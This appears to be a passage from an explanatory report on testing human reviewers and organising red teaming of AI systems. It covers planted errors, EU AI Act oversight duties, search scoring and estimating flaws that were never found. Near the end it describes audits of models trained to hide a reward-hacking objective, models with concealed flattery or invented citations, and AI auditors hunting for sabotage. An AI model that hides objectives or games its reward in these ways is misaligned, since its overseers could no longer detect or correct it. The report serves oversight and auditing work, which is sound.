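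An organisation can test whether reviewers are just recognising planted errors they have seen before by comparing how often they catch new and repeated ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the repeated errors and 50% of the new ones, 50% is the better estimate of their skill. The organisation can also keep one type of error out of the programme for several months, then plant it without warning. If reviewers have improved on every type except that one, the programme has narrowed their attention.

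Planting errors can change how reviewers behave even when they don't recognise the planted errors. In the experiment with blood-cell images, people were more willing to report a target when targets were more common among the test images, which raised both hits and false alarms. A hit rate measured while errors are frequent and feedback is immediate may therefore fall once the planting stops.

Reviewers may also stop looking once they have found a planted error. According to Buser and colleagues, airport screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe after the system tells them it contains no planted threat. A reviewer of AI text could likewise find a planted error on page 2 and skim the remaining pages. The organisation can follow the airports' practice by returning the output without the planted error and asking for a full review.

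Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. They add that it is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer whose pay depends on catching planted errors will focus on finding those. Reviewers have less reason to do this if employers use the results to adjust workloads and training instead.

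### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the summary by Langer and colleagues, overseers should be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They should also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system.

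The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. Neither article sets a minimum hit rate, a maximum caseload or a number of minutes per output. A team given 2 minutes for each check that needs 10 might meet every explicit requirement, unless a court decides that "necessary support" includes enough time.

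These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

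#### Checklists or tests

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist doesn't show whether overseers catch errors, and it has no natural end, because an auditor could keep adding items such as the overseer's skills or the length of shifts. At the other extreme from a long checklist, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight.

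Experiments are expensive, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It's also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, for example after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses in particular may avoid useful systems because they can't tell whether they comply. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could also pass as compliant after the fact.

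One proposal is to use a checklist, and to run an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result even when nobody knows what share of errors the reviewers catch. A hospital can meet every item on the checklist and still have doctors who miss two thirds of the wrong doses. It would be better to base the decision to run an experiment on how much harm a missed error could do, rather than on whether the checklist result is unclear.

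Planted errors could make such tests practical. If they make up 3% of the queue, they take about 3% of reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing them, and they show whether performance changes after an update. Small businesses would still struggle to collect 100 results per reviewer, but they could pool results across the team or across companies that use the same product. Regulators would also have to set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, since a reviewer can reach any hit rate by rejecting more items.

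### When review is the wrong safeguard

Some critics think the EU AI Act relies too heavily on human oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act uses oversight to reduce risk without evidence that it works. The EDPS objects to treating oversight as a safety net that justifies using a defective system, because developers may then put less effort into testing and improving the system. Gaube and colleagues, who support human oversight, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

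The objection is strongest where d' is low. If reviewers have a d' of 0.5 and reject 10% of sound outputs, they catch about 3 of the 15 bad outputs in the batch of 300 and wrongly reject 28 or 29 sound ones. Lowering the AI's error rate from 5% to 4% would also remove 3 bad outputs, without any false alarms or the 600 minutes of review. Even before counting the reviewers' time, such review is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than about nine false alarms.

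An organisation can't always raise its reviewers' d'. People who judge statements by impression alone have an average d' of about 0.24, which is too low for a dependable safeguard, whatever cut-off they use and even if a second person has to approve. In such cases, the organisation can restrict what the system may do, delay its actions so that someone can reverse them, or require outputs in a form that a program can check. It can also choose not to use the system for that task.

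Defenders of review can reply that a low d' often reflects the conditions of review rather than the reviewers' ability. An accountant who can't spot a false revenue figure by reading the report can find it by checking the accounts. The alternatives to human review also miss errors, and an automatic check may miss some that a person would notice. Oversight also has purposes besides detection, such as giving people who are refused a loan someone with the authority to reconsider.

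These replies justify trying to improve d' before giving up on review, but not relying on review while d' is low or unknown. An organisation can keep a loan officer to hear appeals and still assume she will catch none of the system's errors when it decides whether the system is safe enough to use.

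## Organising red teaming: searching for flaws nobody has pointed out

A red team tries to make a system fail, whereas a reviewer judges outputs the system has already produced. For example, a red team might ask a medical chatbot about a child's dose in dozens of ways until one answer is dangerous. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines the practice as structured testing for flaws, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's help. It adds that the field has no consensus on the scope of red teaming or on how to assess it.

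A reviewer with 300 outputs is finished after judging the last one, but a red teamer has no such list and has to decide where to look and when to stop. If she overlooks a flaw, there is no record that she missed it. *One note in three* (2026), which counted errors in 565 notes by AI medical scribes, reports that its figures can only be too low, because they leave out any error that no search pass proposed.

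This makes it impossible to calculate d' in the usual way. The hit rate requires the total number of flaws, which nobody knows. The false-alarm rate requires the number of places without a flaw, and there is no natural way to count those places.

### Scoring a search

Radiologists face the same difficulty when they look for tumours, because a scan may contain none, one or several. Free-response ROC (FROC) analysis measures performance on such tasks. Its name comes from a 1961 experiment in which people pressed a button whenever they heard a faint tone, without knowing how many tones to expect. The textbook chapter *The FROC paradigm and visual search* explains that a radiologist marks every suspicious spot and rates each mark. The FROC curve plots the share of all lesions marked against the average number of wrong marks per case. Unlike a false-alarm rate, that average can exceed 1.

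Applying the method to red teaming requires systems with known flaws. For example, an organisation could plant two flaws in each of ten chatbots and have a red teamer rate her confidence in each report from 1 to 4.

| Reports counted | Planted flaws found | Wrong reports per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 4 | 40% | 0.1 |
| Rated 3 or 4 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Rated 2, 3 or 4 | 70% | 1.2 |
| All | 75% | 3.0 |

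If the developers read all her reports instead of only those rated 3 or 4, they learn of three more planted flaws but have to deal with 26 more reports counted as wrong. Some of those may describe real flaws that nobody planted.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) gives enough data to place a real searcher on such a plot. Its AI checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into scientific papers. In 60 other checks of randomly selected papers, it reported 316 mistakes. People confirmed 263 of these, so it made about 0.9 wrong reports per paper.

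Rewards can move a searcher along the curve. The textbook chapter describes someone looking for a sun hidden behind clouds. If each correct mark earns a dollar and wrong marks cost nothing, he will cover the sky with marks. If each wrong mark costs a dollar, he will make none. A company that pays for every reported flaw can expect many weak reports, and one that embarrasses people over false alarms will hear only about the obvious flaws.

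It helps to limit the number of guesses and define what counts as a flaw. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 auditors had five guesses each at how somebody had sabotaged an experiment. Their instructions listed what did not count, such as messy code and small errors that left the main result unchanged. Without such a definition, the score depends on who sorts the reports. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), an AI searched simulated laboratories for flaws and reported 39. The researchers judged 13 to be true, 15 to be false alarms and 11 to be acceptable limits of a simulation. The share of correct reports is 33% if those 11 count as wrong and 62% if they count as right.

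### How many searchers

If each searcher has a chance q of finding a flaw, and they search independently, the chance that at least one of m searchers finds it is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If each searcher independently has a 20% chance of finding the flaw (q = 0.2), the chance that at least one finds it is 67% with five searchers and 89% with ten.

As with pairs of reviewers, ten searchers who share blind spots do worse than ten who don't. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each searcher has a 38% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. Each searcher still finds 20% of the flaws on average, but together the ten find only 59%, including nearly all the easy flaws and 18% of the hard ones. Four searchers would find about as many if they each had a 20% chance of finding every flaw.

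*HoF-Bench* (2026) shows blind spots shared by AI models. Ten models searched software for real security flaws. All ten found the same 21 flaws, and none found 11 others, nine of which were in programs written in C. Adding a similar model would probably have done little to find those 11.

Professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their computer systems, overlapped much less. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), they found 49 different flaws in a real network, but no individual found more than 13. Most of the testers found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. An organisation that hired only the best tester would have missed nearly three quarters of what the group found.

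### Mixing people and AI

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often reviewers of scientific papers make the same criticisms. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Two human reviewers made the same criticism in 3.1% of comparisons, and two AI reviewers did so in 21.0%.

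These figures exaggerate the contrast because they measure the share of all possible pairs of points that match, and the maximum share is lower for longer reviews. Two identical reviews of nine points form 81 pairs, of which only nine match, or 11%. Two identical reviews of four points reach 25%. Human reviews averaged 8.8 points, while the AI reviewers, which could make at most five, averaged 4.2. The human overlap was roughly a quarter of its possible maximum and the AI overlap nearly nine tenths, so by this measure the AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as the humans, rather than seven times.

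The human figure is also imprecise. An AI judge decided which criticisms matched, and judging by its error rates, about half of the human matches it reported were false. Kim and colleagues corrected for this, but a small mistake in the correction would considerably change a figure as low as 3%.

Somebody assembling a team can more easily use the share of one person's points that another searcher also raises. A second human raised 26% of a human reviewer's points, and a single AI raised 27%. Three AIs together raised 46%, but would have raised about 61% if they were independent. The first AI added to a human team therefore seems to add about as much variety as another person would, but the second and third add less.

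About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were not made by any human reviewer, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Some came from reading the authors' code, which one scientist reported rarely doing because it takes so long. The AI reviewers also complained that information was missing when the paper contained it, and they misjudged what was normal in a field. People who know the field can filter out such complaints.

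Low overlap doesn't prove that each reviewer missed what the others found. A reviewer may notice a weakness but decide it isn't worth mentioning, and the AI reviewers could raise only five points. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need to test them on material whose errors are already known.

### Subtle flaws and instructions to look

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They made each error subtle, clear or blatant, then gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. The table shows average detection rates for the astrophysics papers, leaving out two systems that found almost nothing.

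| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% |

Blatant errors were easiest to find in every row, but "subtle" general errors were easier to find than "clear" ones. The subtle errors included typos and repeated words, which a reader can spot in a single sentence, while the clear ones included contradictions between the methods and results, which require comparing distant parts of the paper. A tester should therefore measure how hard a planted flaw is to find instead of relying on the label its author gave it.

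The coding agent Claude Code found many more of the astrophysics errors when given detailed instructions. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 29% of them. With detailed instructions, and the same model and tools, it found 61%. A much shorter prompt that only named four kinds of error, with examples, led it to find 53%, but 17% of its complaints about unaltered papers were false, compared with 7% for the one-sentence request and 3.5% for the detailed instructions. The NASA scientists in the section on expertise similarly found more false citations once they had a list of errors to look for.

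Skepthical, a reviewing system by Zubeldia and colleagues, has to read the cited papers, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Claude Code, which could have downloaded those papers but never did, found 27%. A red team leader who wants searchers to use a particular method should require it.

Whether one system caught a citation error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. If they were fully independent, the pair would find 1 − 0.53 × 0.73 = 61% of those errors. This estimate is rough because there were only 45 citation errors, but it suggests that a team can add variety by giving searchers different methods as well as by choosing different people or models. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

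### Expertise and hours

There is little direct evidence on how red teamers' expertise affects what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by who took part, from crowdworkers to subject specialists. Such exercises usually differ in their targets and rules too, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of expertise. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends using experts to find deep-seated weaknesses and members of the public to widen the range of problems a search covers. This division of labour is plausible, since an expert in explosives can recognise a dangerous recipe, while a teenager may know how teenagers talk to a chatbot. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most red teamers companies employ know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics.

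The penetration testers kept submitting flaws throughout the time they had, which suggests that each would have found more with extra time. The time they spent actively typing was unrelated to their success, but this compares different people, and a slow tester may need more hours to find as much as a fast one.

AI searchers often stop too soon. In the same study, one AI agent reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes and another in just under two hours. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that when a file contained nine flaws, AI models typically reported only three or four. One model found 91% of the flaws in C files with a single flaw, but 39% in files with nine. People also tend to stop early when they search images for rare targets. A red team can guard against this by setting a minimum number of hours or attempts in advance and asking searchers to continue after their first find.

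A falling rate of discovery is a reasonable signal to stop, but only for the method the team is using. If a team finds 12 flaws in the first week, 6 in the second and 3 in the third, and the weekly number keeps halving, it will find only 3 more. But the rate may be falling because the team has run out of ideas, and a new member with another approach could raise it again.

### A search for a hidden objective

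In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a flaw that a model had learned to conceal. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model and to keep this secret. Teams that did not know this objective then searched for it using behavioural tests, the model's internal activity and its training data.

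*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). With four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Because only one team lacked the data, its failure might reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of access. Even so, that team could have honestly reported finding no hidden objective in a model that had one.

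People can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The investigator had ten guesses for each model and succeeded if any of them was correct.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. Summaries of automated test conversations lowered it to 30.9%, because the investigator followed the leads in them and explored less on its own. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded with 51% of the models in the easiest group and 22% in the hardest.

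One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator who never claims to work at Anthropic will see nothing wrong, however long the chat lasts. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model rarely discovered the behaviour. When the investigator could also make the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

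### Estimating what nobody found

Two teams that search separately can estimate how many flaws both of them missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes the method to the mathematician George Pólya. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and they have c in common, the total is about

ab/c

Suppose Team A finds 20 flaws, Team B finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. Team B found 5 of Team A's 20, or 25%. If the 15 flaws it found are also 25% of all flaws, there are 60 in total. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain.

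When the overlap is small, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in it. With 3 flaws in common it would be 100, and with 8 it would be about 38. The estimate is also too low if both teams are more likely to find easy flaws than hard ones. Suppose there are 20 easy flaws and 100 hard ones. Team A finds 12 easy and 8 hard flaws, and Team B finds 8 easy and 7 hard ones. By chance, they will have about five in common, nearly all easy. The formula then gives about 60, half the true total of 120.

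The formula can also greatly overestimate the total. If one team looks for privacy leaks and the other for dangerous medical advice, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the estimate will be huge. Both teams should therefore search the same areas without sharing their finds. Having more searchers also helps. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

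*STADS* (2018) borrows another method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have yet to see. In software testing, each random input is like an animal an ecologist catches, and each kind of behaviour is like a species. The chance that the next input reveals a new kind of behaviour is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. If 1,000 random prompts to a chatbot turn up 10 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the next prompt has about a 1% chance of revealing another new kind. A team can use this to estimate how quickly more testing of the same sort will find new failures.

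### When random tests find no failure

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n random inputs is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failure in 300 random trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The figure of 352 drafts in the section on error frequency comes from the same calculation.

The rule assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If she notices only a share H of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × H). If H is 50%, 300 trials without a recorded failure rule out only failure rates above 2%.

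The trials also have to be a random sample of the inputs the claim covers, but a red team chooses inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. If 3,000 attacks all fail, the success rate of that mix of attacks is probably below 0.1%, but an attack that nobody tried could still work every time. Testing 3,000 rewordings of one attack may teach the team little more than testing a few.

Even a valid limit may give little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, somebody who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

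### What a red-team report should state

"Nothing found" may mean that the system is sound, that the team was unsuited to finding the flaw or that it hardly looked. To let readers judge which is likely, a report should state:

- the version of the system, and whether the team could use its training data and internal activity or only chat with it
- how many people and AI models searched, what they knew, what instructions they had and whether they worked separately
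- how many hours they spent and attempts they made, and why they stopped
- which kinds of flaw they looked for, which they left out and what counted as a flaw
- how many flaws they claimed, how many survived checking and how many more than one searcher found
- what share of planted flaws they found, for each kind

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also measures whether a flaw reappears on a second attempt and how much it differs from known flaws. These measures help a developer decide what to fix, but they cover only the flaws a team has found.

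For a report of no flaws, the share of planted flaws found is the most useful number. Suppose that before the search, people thought there was a chance p that the system had a certain flaw, and the team finds such flaws with probability s. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists becomes

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

With p at 30%, the results are as follows.

| Share of such flaws the team finds | Chance the flaw exists after "nothing found" |
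|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

If a team finds 90% of obvious planted flaws but only 20% of subtle ones, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a subtle flaw only from 30% to 26%.
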